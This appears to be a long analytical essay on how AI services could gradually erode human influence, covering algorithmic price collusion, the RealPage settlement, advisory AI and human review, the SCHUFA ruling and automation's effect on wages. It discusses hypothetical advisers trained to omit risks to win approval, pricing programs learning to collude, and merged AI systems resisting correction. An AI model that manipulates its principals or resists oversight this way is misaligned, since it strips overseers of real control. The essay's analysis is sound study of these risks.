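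In the study's 2020 working paper, the software raised margins, the gap between a station's prices and its costs, by 9 per cent on average, but only at stations with competitors. If the software had only cut costs or predicted demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without a rival. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when one station adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent when both did. This pattern is consistent with the software weakening competition, although Assad and colleagues knew of no direct evidence that any brand or software company had behaved anticompetitively.

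Drivers influence a petrol station mainly by going to another one. The risk of losing customers keeps prices down without any driver having to campaign for it, which makes this a case of implicit alignment. If each station's software quickly matches its competitors' price cuts, a cut wins few extra customers, so stations have little reason to make one. Drivers can still choose among the same stations, but their choice has less effect on the price.

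The loss is small, though. If a station earned 8 cents a litre, a 28 per cent rise in that margin would add little more than 2 cents to the price. Drivers can still buy less petrol or vote for stricter rules, and the station owners, who receive the extra money, can switch the software off. So consumers lost some influence to owners, which is different from everyone losing control. Price-fixing is also much older than software, and neighbouring stations have often kept prices high just by watching each other's signs.

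The two-station result also seems to fail Critch's test, since one station that prices without the software may be enough to prevent the increase. The arrangement lasts because both stations profit from it. Among the 100 firms, by contrast, every firm ends up worse off but still can't gain by leaving.

Drexler lists conditions that make collusion between AI systems easier: few participants, similar systems, repeated decisions and actions that everyone can observe. He was writing about systems that answer questions, but two petrol stations that post their prices publicly and change them all day fit the list closely. He thinks designers can easily prevent collusion by using many different systems and giving each one little information about the others. A government could ask for that in a market, but the sellers have no reason to want it because they gain from the high prices.

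### Landlords with a common supplier

Competitors can also buy their software from the same company. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss collusion among the "spokes", the businesses that adopt one supplier's software. The best-known American case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents. Landlords gave RealPage private lease data, and its software used the pooled data to advise landlords competing for the same tenants. The US Department of Justice and several states sued in August 2024, arguing that this allowed landlords to align their rents instead of competing. RealPage denied wrongdoing.

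In November 2025 RealPage agreed to settle the federal case without admitting liability or paying a fine. The settlement bars the software from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and RealPage may train it only on private data at least a year old. The company must also change features that discouraged rent cuts, and accept a monitor. Separately, a group of landlords agreed to pay more than $140 million to settle lawsuits by tenants.

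The federal case against RealPage ended in a settlement, so it didn't establish how much the software had raised rents. But it showed that a government could still make a company change a widely used service. That was easier because the landlords were sharing private data, which investigators could find and a settlement could restrict. The simulated programs of Calvano and colleagues learned from prices that every competitor could see, so a ban on sharing private data would not have stopped them.

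### A crash that everyone could see

Interacting programs can also produce an unwanted result within minutes. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then recovered in what is now known as the Flash Crash. According to a joint report by the two federal market regulators, an investment company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

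Other firms' high-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised trading volume without bringing in lasting buyers, and the selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, at its lowest that day. A safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Another cause of the fall was a London trader, who later admitted trying to mislead other traders with large orders he meant to cancel.

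The selling program was a bounded service because it would have stopped after the last contract, and the company that started it did not want prices to collapse. People noticed the collapse at once because they knew what the same shares had cost a few minutes earlier. The exchange had a mechanism ready to pause trading, and exchanges later cancelled the trades with the most absurd prices.

Drivers in Germany had no such benchmark. Two extra cents a litre are hard to notice when oil prices fluctuate, and economists took several years to estimate the effect. In his essay, Critch points out that a slow war offers more chances to make peace than one that automated systems fight in moments. Slow economic changes also leave more time to intervene, but that only helps if somebody notices the problem.

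### Whether services merge into agents

All this assumes that the services remain separate. Drexler warned that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. He therefore wanted researchers to study how to design stable services and what makes a system start to act like an agent. He expected systems that people deliberately build to pursue open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, to be particularly difficult.

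Drexler also describes a weaker effect, which he calls a tropism, after the way plants grow towards light. Companies maintain useful software and scrap the rest, so the services that survive look as if they were trying to survive. Services that earn money attract more computing power, so the economy tends to gather resources even though no single service seeks them. He thinks it would be as wrong to call this a will as to say that an ecosystem has one. A tropism can't plan to deceive a regulator, although the companies that benefit from it can lobby against the regulator.

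Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted that the services would stay separate. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), which he wrote after several conversations with Drexler, he argued that companies would remove people from the process to be more efficient, including chief executives who could no longer improve on the AI's advice. He argued that companies would then combine their narrow systems into one that both decides and acts, and might give it an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

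Ngo gives several reasons to expect separate services to merge into a single system. Many tasks don't divide neatly into parts. To write his essay, for example, he had to keep his whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he doesn't see how separate services could share that work. People also use the same mental abilities for most of what they do, so if many services need similar abilities, a single system may be cheaper. If the services stay separate, something has to coordinate them. That coordinator would need broad knowledge and long-range plans, and might itself become the dangerous agent. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the coordinator out of bounded services too, so they disagree mainly about whether such an arrangement could compete with a unified system.

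Developments since then have mostly supported Ngo's view of shared abilities. Drexler thought it implausible that training a single system from start to finish would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. Driving still mostly relies on specialised systems, but large language models have turned out much broader than he expected. Drexler also wanted diversity among systems as a safeguard, but copies of a model share the same training, so thousands of copies in different companies may make the same mistakes or respond to a situation in the same way.

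A broad system can still do bounded tasks, and being identical doesn't by itself make its copies work together. The spread of AI agents by late 2026 is stronger evidence for Ngo, because it shows that customers want systems that choose their own steps. As Drexler expected, most of these agents still work on finite assignments from people. Ngo's final step, in which a company hands all its decisions to one system and tells it to maximise shareholder value, has not become normal business practice. But the means to do this are much more available than they were in 2019, and a company could reach that point gradually by giving its agents longer assignments and checking them less often.

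The argument that people could lose influence applies whether or not services merge. Two petrol stations can weaken their customers' bargaining position with programs that only set prices, and companies can pursue a misleading measure with a service that only writes letters.

Merging the services could make the loss of control worse. While the services are separate, people in each company still decide what to ask for, and a regulator can change one service at a time, as the Department of Justice did with RealPage. A merged system with an open-ended goal might have reason to prevent such changes, and the older arguments about AI takeover would then apply to it. The most extreme endings in Christiano's and Critch's essays depend on such systems.

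## Who decides when AI advises and people approve

As long as AI services only make recommendations, people keep the right to refuse them. A board can reject a plan, a judge can ignore a risk score, and a loan officer can lend to someone with a poor rating. This formal right to decide is nominal authority, which differs from effective control, the ability to change what happens. Suppose a loan officer has four minutes for each application, sees little besides the score, and has to write a memo whenever she departs from it. She has nominal authority over every decision but little effective control, because the bank would lend to almost the same people if it followed the scores automatically.

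A person who approves an AI's recommendations has effective control only if she can notice a bad one and has an alternative she can realistically take. How often she agrees with the AI is weak evidence of whether she has that control. A doctor who accepts 99 of 100 recommendations may have checked them all carefully and found one mistake.

### Drexler's case that leaders will stay in charge

In his 2019 report, Drexler argues that competition gives leaders little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. He concedes that where AI systems make better decisions than people, counting both speed and quality, competition will drive people to let the systems decide. This applies above all to tactical decisions such as steering a vehicle, launching a defensive missile or trading shares at high frequency, where a fast response is often critical. A trading firm that made a person approve each order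 would lose money to firms that didn't.

Strategic decisions guide action over a long period, so their quality matters more than their speed. People can choose a strategy slowly and still act quickly under it. For example, American planners have revised US nuclear strategy over decades, although it provides for a very swift counterstrike.

Drexler then argues that a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A company can have a service draw up several good plans and let the board choose among them. The company loses little quality, because all the plans are good, and little time, because directors in a hurry can scan the list and pick one by instinct. If the board also gave up the choice, it would gain a small and shrinking benefit but run a growing risk that the system chose something the directors didn't want. Drexler therefore expects senior leaders to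 keep their authority unless more powerful people remove them.

This argument is convincing about nominal authority but weaker about effective control, because directors who pick by instinct from a list they couldn't have written depend heavily on whatever wrote it. It also covers only the people at the top. The clerks and middle managers who used to prepare the options may no longer have a role.

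### Advice designed to win acceptance

The quality of the options an advisory service offers depends on what developers train it to do. Suppose a service recommends closing an old factory, which would save a company 10 million. An honest report that mentions the risk of a strike has a 60 per cent chance of persuading the board, while a misleading one that omits the risk has a 90 per cent chance. If developers score the service by the average savings its advice produces, the honest report scores 6 million and the misleading one scores 9 million.

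Drexler's remedy is to score advice by what would happen if the client followed it. If p is the chance that the client accepts and V is the value of the advice once accepted, the score should be V rather than p × V. Both reports then score 10, so the service gains nothing by hiding the strike. Hiding it isn't penalized either, so developers would still have to reward honesty separately. They would also have to estimate V fairly. If they looked only at clients who took the advice, a service could improve its record by discouraging difficult clients from accepting, just as a surgeon can by turning away the sickest patients.

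Drexler concedes that the market may not reward better advice. If developers compete and measure success by demand, the most appealing advice will win, and he expects it will often be harmful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. Without counter-pressure, he thinks, competition will often favour systems that strongly manipulate people's choices. This weakens his case about strategy, because the leaders who choose among the options also choose which advisory service to buy. A chief executive who enjoys takeovers may well prefer a service that keeps finding good reasons for them.

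### Whether the chief executive still has a job

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo predicted that companies would drop chief executives who couldn't improve on an AI's advice. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments. He agreed that AI would take over tactical decisions that need quick responses, but weakly expected people to stay involved in nearly all important decisions, at least until problems such as cancer and global poverty had been solved. He compared this to how he uses Google Maps, following almost every instruction but checking that the app isn't sending him down a closed road. He thought a company run entirely by AI would gain little over one where people check the AI's advice, because AI does most of the thinking in both and the check takes little time.

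Ngo answered that a person in this position can only stop the AI. The AI would do the work of today's chief executives, and people would be left with the role of today's boards of directors. Shah responded that people have significant control over today's chief executives, at least compared with the control they could expect over a superintelligent system with a long-term goal.

Both men expect people to check plans rather than devise them, so they disagree mainly about how much control checking provides. Drexler's distinction between participation, guidance and monitoring is useful here, although he drew it for AI research rather than company management. Participation means acting inside a process, which can slow it down. Guidance means setting the objectives and assessing the results, and monitoring means watching so as to step in when something goes wrong. Shah no longer participates in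 finding a route, but he still chooses the destination and watches the road, so he keeps effective control of the journey.

He is unusually well placed to notice bad advice, though, because a closed road has a barrier across it. A bad company strategy may look fine for years, and by then the directors may have nothing to compare it with. Boards already have some of this trouble with human chief executives, but they can call in auditors, question other managers and hire a replacement who thinks differently.

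Competition could also shorten the checks. In a book excerpt published in August 2026 as MIT Sloan's *'No One Works Here' urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, Paul Cheek, who lectures on entrepreneurship at MIT, argues that companies will fall behind if they insist on human involvement in decisions a machine could already have made. This is advice to managers rather than a measurement. Cheek adds that he doesn't mean all decisions, and his argument doesn't settle Ngo and Shah's disagreement because they differ over the decisions he excludes.

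### Small decisions that settle large ones

Even if leaders keep every strategic decision, delegating tactical decisions to AI services might gradually determine their strategy. Imagine a supermarket chain whose directors want to buy mainly from local farms. One service picks the cheapest reliable supplier for each delivery, another sets prices, and a third allocates shelf space. After three years, many of the farms have lost their contracts, some have closed, and the chain has rebuilt its warehouses to suit large suppliers. When the directors next review their strategy, an advisory service correctly reports that buying locally would be far too expensive. The directors still make the final choice, but thousands of small, quick purchasing decisions have already ruled out the option they wanted.

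The directors could have prevented this with a rule that, say, 30 per cent of vegetables must come from local farms, and a monthly report on the total. Drexler notes that leaders normally revise long-term strategies as circumstances change, and a chain that did so every few months would have caught the problem early. Delegating tactical decisions therefore determines strategy only when nobody limits those decisions or monitors their combined effect. That can happen with human buyers too, although a buyer who visits the farms is likely to hear that they are in trouble.

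Whether a decision counts as tactical also depends on who is looking at it. Refusing one mortgage is routine for a bank that decides thousands, but it may determine where the applicant lives for the next twenty years. In Drexler's argument, the bank's leaders have a list of excellent options to choose from, but the applicant has none.

Handovers also make it riskier for leaders to reject a plan. If the supermarket chain has dismissed its buyers and nobody left knows how to do their work, rejecting the service's plan could leave the shelves empty. The directors will then accept a worse plan than they would have before.

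### The power to propose

A model from political economy shows how much a bad fallback can matter. In *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied referendums in which a public body proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback budget takes effect, usually one set by law. The model assumes that the proposer, called the agenda setter, wants the largest budget it can get. Its reasons may be sincere, as when a school superintendent believes that schools deserve more money.

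Applying the model to AI advice is only an illustration, since an AI service doesn't itself want a large budget. But the company that sells the service may want one, and may train the service accordingly. Suppose a city's transport director wants to spend 50 million a year on traffic software. If she rejects a proposal, an old contract continues at 20 million. She dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount, so she will accept any proposal between 20 and 80 million. An adviser that profits from higher spending, and gives her only a yes-or-no choice, can therefore obtain up to 80 million. She approves the proposal freely, but at 80 million she is no better off than if nobody had advised her.

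In general, if the chooser's ideal is m and the fallback q is lower, the proposer can obtain up to 2m − q. The director would accept at most 60 with a fallback of 40, but up to 100 with a fallback of 0. Romer and Rosenthal point out that a rule cutting an agency's budget to zero unless legislators renew it may increase spending, even though it looks strict, because legislators will approve a large budget to avoid having no agency. An organisation that can't function without its AI service is in a similar position whenever it considers the service's next proposal.

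The proposer's power shrinks if the director has better alternatives. Here is what she would choose from different sets of offers, with the fallback still at 20 and ties going to the proposal:

| Offers | Her choice |
|---|---|
| 80 | 80 |
| 80, 90 and 100 | 80 |
| 80, plus 60 from a rival adviser | 60 |
| 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 | 50 |

Offering more options doesn't help if they all suit the adviser. Competing advisers help more, because each can win the contract by moving closer to what the director wants, and if they keep doing so they end up at 50. That may not happen if they use the same underlying model or learn not to undercut each other, as some pricing programs do. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition to make the proposals would bring the result all the way back to what the middle voter wants.

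The director could also write 50 into the contract herself, but only if she knew what a system at that price should contain. Drexler would have the adviser show her options with different trade-offs, and leave out an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. That removes bad plans, but dozens may remain because each extra million might shorten journeys a little, and something still has to pick the five she sees.

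So far the director has known exactly how good the fallback is. Suppose the adviser convinces her that the old contract is as bad as spending only 10. She will then accept spending of up to 90, which is 40 away from her ideal, even though the old contract is only 30 away. Her right to refuse guarantees that she never ends up worse off than with the fallback only when she has accurate information about it.

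### How people use the right to refuse

People who review AI advice can fail by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls these failures over-reliance and under-reliance. Suppose a service handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the mistakes but also overturns a tenth of the 900 correct answers removes 50 errors and adds 90. She has effective control because she has changed many outcomes, but the results are worse than if she had approved everything.

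*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, that tested over-reliance directly. Participants were asked difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could answer that they didn't know. Some could also consult AI advice that was almost always wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult it.

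The third experiment added financial stakes for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. Among them, people with AI were right only 17 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for people without it, yet they reported roughly twice as much confidence. In the fourth, the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, which raised the share of "don't know" answers among people with AI from 2 to 8 per cent. That was still far below the 41 per cent among people who had the same stakes but no AI. The pattern was much the same in a later experiment where the advice appeared unrequested.

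Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately made the advice bad, because following good advice is sensible and would have told them little. Their experiments therefore don't show how often real advice misleads people, and the stakes were a few cents on film trivia, far lower than in decisions about a company's future. But the participants were free to ignore the AI, and most of them seldom did, even when wrong answers cost them money.

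Getting people to think before they see the advice may help. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports better accuracy from combining independent human and AI judgments. An organisation could ask a loan officer for her own view first and send the file to a colleague if her view differs from the AI's score. This takes more effort than approving the score, because she has to do the work that the service was supposed to save.

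### Rules that require a human in the loop

Governments have often responded to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded that most of the evidence is against all three approaches.

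A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid, because an official can sign whatever the software recommends. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Many policies recommend explaining how an algorithm reached its result to make oversight meaningful, but these explanations can lead people to trust wrong results more. But Green cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

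American judges regularly depart from risk scores, often to detain people who would have been released based on their scores, and they tend to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Green counts this as a failure of oversight, and it is one if the purpose is better decisions, but it also shows that these judges have kept effective control. Evidence that people oversee algorithms poorly is therefore not always evidence that they have lost control.

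Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed tools look acceptable and shift the blame to junior staff. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. Green would instead require an agency to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to adopt it only after public review and approval.

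The transport director's problem suggests another reason to put the main decision there. Before a government adopts a service, its staff can still do the job the old way, so refusing is relatively easy. Once those staff have gone, an official who rejects a recommendation may have nothing to put in its place. Public review could still fail if the agency controls what the public learns about the tool, but the old way of working would still be available when people made the choice.

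### When there is too much to approve

Even competent, careful reviewers can run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. Engineers submit these changes as "pull requests", which colleagues traditionally read before the code goes into the product. The company reached the goal after ten months, by which time AI tools were writing about 90 per cent of the changes.

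The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share on which a person commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before, roughly three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

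Because the total number of changes tripled, the number that received a written human comment rose by around two thirds, on a rough calculation from the company's figures. The number that no person reviewed at all rose about ninefold. People did more careful checking than before, but it covered a much smaller share of what the company built.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes were no more likely than others to need quick repairs. Perhaps the old reviews had caught little that mattered, or the AI reviewers caught it instead. The measures would miss slower problems, such as code that nobody at the company understands well enough to change. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so other firms may not go as far. Many of the tools were agents rather than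 bounded services, although reviewers would face the same shortage of time whatever produced the extra work.

A broader set of data supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so it may be due more to which contributors use AI than to how reviewers treat AI code. Contributors classed as "fleet operators" had the lowest review rate, at under 30 per cent, but people had reviewed only about half of that group's changes even before AI agents were in use.

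Reviewers can use AI to cope with the volume of code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but the results don't suggest that this solves the volume problem. A quarter used it to decide which parts of a change deserved their attention. That may be a good use of scarce time, but it also gives the service some of an agenda setter's power, since a reviewer is unlikely to object to code she never looks at.

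### When a score counts as a decision

European law has had to settle whether a recommendation can itself be a decision. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union better known as *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and told it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the details and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

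The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law with safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. People subject to such decisions can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

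The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the lender couldn't explain it because SCHUFA had never told it how the score worked. OQ could have asked both companies and still not learned why she had been turned down.

In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that any harm came from lenders' independent decisions, the National Law Review reports. It based its ruling on what normally determined the outcome, even though the lender had formal authority over the decision. The ruling also narrows the loophole that Green had criticised two years earlier, because a credit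 agency can no longer escape Article 22 just because somebody else formally makes the decision.

The ruling doesn't guarantee that people will get their loans or require credit scoring to stop. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether an exemption in German law permits the scoring. It is also open to dispute whether a lender who combines a score with other information "draws strongly" on the score. Where Article 22 entitles people to human intervention, the person who intervenes may defer to the score as readily as the person who made the original decision.

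The ruling protects individuals against decisions made with their personal data. A refused applicant can use it to question her own score, but a neighbourhood cannot use it to influence how lenders score its residents. The ruling also does not cover the supermarket directors or the transport official, whose advisers can shape a decision just as strongly without processing anyone's personal data.

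## Work, income and consumer choice when tasks are automated one by one

Most people influence the economy mainly through their jobs and their shopping. Workers have bargaining power because employers who need their work have to offer terms they will accept. Their wages then give them power as consumers, because shops and manufacturers compete for their money.

A worker's bargaining power depends on what her employer would lose if she left. Suppose a negotiator at an insurance company earns 200 a day and brings in 400. If nobody could replace her, she could ask for nearly 400. Once an AI service can do the same work for 120, the company has no reason to pay her more than that, whatever she brings in. The company doesn't have to install the service, because the threat of doing so is enough to hold down her pay. Bargaining power can therefore fall before anyone loses a job, so employment figures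 won't show the decline.

Workers also use this power for purposes other than pay. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people go on strike and prefer to work in some industries rather than others. A company whose business many people find repugnant has to pay extra to attract good staff. If it can use competent AI services instead, it no longer has to pay that extra amount.

People can have spending power without doing useful work for anyone, as pensioners do. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so most producers have to please households. But each household influences what gets produced in proportion to what it spends. If wages in a town fell by half and the profits of local business owners rose by the same amount, total spending might hardly change, but builders would build fewer small flats and more villas.

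Consumers can also lose influence while keeping their money. Pricing software can reduce the benefit of shopping around, and consumers may stop choosing for themselves. For example, a family might let a service order its weekly groceries at the lowest price that meets a list of requirements. Supermarkets then compete to satisfy the list. If the bread gets worse in a way the list doesn't cover, the family keeps buying from the same baker until someone complains and changes the list.

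### When one task in ten still needs a person

Whether wages keep giving people influence depends partly on what happens when services do most tasks but not all. Suppose settling an insurance claim takes ten steps, each of which costs 10 when a person does it. Services take over nine of the steps at a hundredth of the cost. A claim now costs 10.9 instead of 100, and 10 of that, or 92 per cent, pays for the one step a person still does. People earn a tenth as much per claim as before, so the company would have to settle ten times as many claims to keep all of them employed.

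The 92 per cent figure also depends on every claim needing all ten steps in fixed proportions. The company might use the expensive human step less, for example by running extra automatic checks instead of sending an inspector. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, s, to measure how easily firms can replace one task with another. When one task becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to another, firms use about s per cent less of it relative to the other.

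The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. The labour share is the part of national income that pays for human work. If services do a share b of all tasks, and r is the cost of a service relative to a person for the same amount of work, then

labour share = (1 − b) / [(1 − b) + b × r^(1 − s)]

This follows from the cost function in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). With 90 per cent of tasks automated, it gives these labour shares:

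| Elasticity of substitution (s) | Services cost 1/100 as much as people | Services cost 1/10,000 as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 92% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.001% |

If s is below 1, firms can't easily do without the human tasks, so a larger share of spending goes to people as AI services get cheaper. The same effect has made haircuts expensive compared with televisions. If s is 1, buyers spend a fixed fraction of their money on each task, so people's share of spending equals the share of tasks they still do. If s is above 1, buyers shift their spending from human tasks to the cheaper automated ones. Korinek and Suh generally assume that s is below 1, because they divide work into very small tasks that are hard to substitute for one another. Nobody has measured s for an economy in which AI does 90 per cent of the work, and the table shows how much the results change with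 its value.

When s is below 1, the remaining human tasks can become more valuable as automation advances. The insurer's services may prepare thousands of claims a day, but none of them earns the company anything until a person completes the last step. The cheaper and faster the other nine steps become, the more the company will pay to get the tenth done. In Korinek and Suh's model, the highest wage the economy could support rises without limit as automation approaches 100 per cent of tasks. Once a service can do the last task too, the wage drops to the cost of the machine that could replace the worker.

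### Where the relative cost comes from

The formula simplifies by assuming that workers are interchangeable and can move immediately to any remaining task, that markets are competitive, and that the list of tasks is fixed. It also takes r as given, although r depends on wages, which automation changes.

In Korinek and Suh's model, r depends on how much work the available machines can do compared with the available people. With 90 per cent of tasks automated and s = 0.5, r is 1 and people receive 10 per cent of income if machines can do nine times as much work as all the people together. If machines can do 90 times as much, r falls to 0.01 and people receive 53 per cent. People receive 92 per cent only if machines can do 900 times as much. The hopeful figures therefore apply to an economy that has both automated most tasks and built an enormous number of machines to do them.

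The law also affects r. Kulveit and colleagues note that human work is subject to minimum wages, safety rules, income taxes and social security contributions, and that AI faces few equivalents. If a worker receives 100 but costs her employer 125 after contributions, an AI service that costs 115 will replace her, even though the resources it uses are worth more than her wage.

The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson identify five types of technology that affect workers, and MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained* (2026) reports that only the type that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for them. For example, a data-centre technician who used to inspect equipment now also interprets streams of data with AI support. Korinek and Suh had already argued that jobs like this recombine small tasks that existed before. Writing prompts for a language model was a new job, but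 it consists of deciding what one wants, typing, reading and judging, and AI may already be able to do some of these. A new job therefore protects people only if AI services can't do at least part of it.

### How wages can rise and then collapse

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment in machines. Automation lowers wages by crowding workers into the remaining tasks, while investment raises them by making workers scarcer relative to machines. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the model, adds that wages may fall if automation goes too fast, even if some tasks are never automated.

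An example with their equations shows how sudden the fall can be. At first, 90 per cent of tasks are automated, s = 0.5 and machines can do 90 times as much work as people. New services then raise the automated share to 99 per cent before anyone has built more machines. The remaining 1 per cent of tasks can't employ everyone at a wage above the cost of a service, so some people return to automated tasks and work for what a service would cost. Output rises by 73 per cent, but the wage falls by 96 per cent and the labour share drops from 53 per cent to about 1 per cent.

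If machine capacity then grows elevenfold, people become scarce again. The wage recovers to three times its original level, although the labour share reaches only 9 per cent. Workers would be far richer than before, but their spending would be a much smaller share of the total.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, two of which end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can perform every task people can.

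| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink quickly at first, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

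Of the model's scenarios, the bout of automation is the closest to an economy in which AI services do most tasks but not all. Wages recover in this scenario, but a decade is a long time for workers to go without savings or leverage, and laws and habits that people adopt during the slump may outlast it. The model leaves out politics, so it can't show whether workers would regain the influence they lost along with their pay.

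The speed of automation affects wages even if some tasks are always left for people. With the parameter values Korinek and Suh use, wages grow in the long run as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18 per cent a year. If it shrinks faster, investment never catches up with automation and wages stagnate at a low level.

Two of their extensions are less hopeful for workers. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that supply eventually limits what more investment can achieve. In their simulation, even at the business-as-usual pace of automation, wages then peak after about ten years, and labour has no scarcity value after 25 years. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of star workers earns ever more while automation devalues most people's skills. Labour's share of income could then be high even though only a few hundred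 thousand people have much influence.

In a third extension, society can reserve some jobs for people even though machines could do them, as it might with priests and judges. If there are enough of these "nostalgic" jobs, wages keep growing after full automation becomes possible. Explicit control would then serve the purpose that implicit alignment used to serve. This only works if a rule binds employers, since each would save money by breaking it.

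### High wages without leverage

In the most extreme case, which Restrepo (2025) examines in *We Won't be Missed*, AI can perform every kind of work for some finite amount of computing power, and the supply of computing power is assumed to grow without limit. Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, running logistics or making decisions, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and live performance, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it.

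In Restrepo's model, AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, because people do it for less than the computing power would cost. In both kinds of work, no one can earn more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Since computing power keeps growing while the amount of human work is fixed, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

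Yet Restrepo finds that total wages end up no lower than they were before AI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce what people produced before AI. If markets already arrange production efficiently, this move can't increase total output, so the workers must already produce at least as much outside the zone, and in a competitive economy they earn what they add to output.

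Restrepo's guarantee is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios because the two results use different starting points. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages peak under partial automation, then fall after full automation to the level they would have with no automation. Workers in 2026 already benefit from extensive machinery, so neither model rules out a fall in their pay from its present level.

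The guarantee also has an exception if the zone without AI needs land or energy, because it then has to compete for them with the rest of the economy, and wages could end up lower. Restrepo thinks the scope for this is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of such resources and partly because people own them. But most people own little land and no power stations, so for them the exception could mean absolute disempowerment.

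Pay for a particular skill may hold up for years before it falls. When an AI service takes over ordinary letters, a translator can move to contracts and poetry, and may even earn more there. According to Restrepo, her pay drops when AI can do the last of her tasks, because she has no other tasks to move to. The adjustment is gradual if a shortage of computing power sets the pace, but pay can fall suddenly if better algorithms set it. Translators who judge their prospects by last year's income would have little warning of a sudden fall.

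Restrepo's title refers to what would happen if people stopped working. If half of them did so today, the economy would collapse, but in his model they would not be missed. People could therefore earn more than ever and still have almost no bargaining power over the economy as a whole. Waiters might be able to strike for better hours at a restaurant whose customers want human waiters, but a general strike would have little effect on the economy.

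Restrepo's vanishing labour share and Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios depend on AI being able to do every task. Wages can collapse temporarily even if AI can't do every task, and permanently if automation is fast enough or some resource is fixed. The 0.1 per cent in the table for s = 2 also arises without full automation, because hardly anyone pays for the tenth of tasks that still need people.

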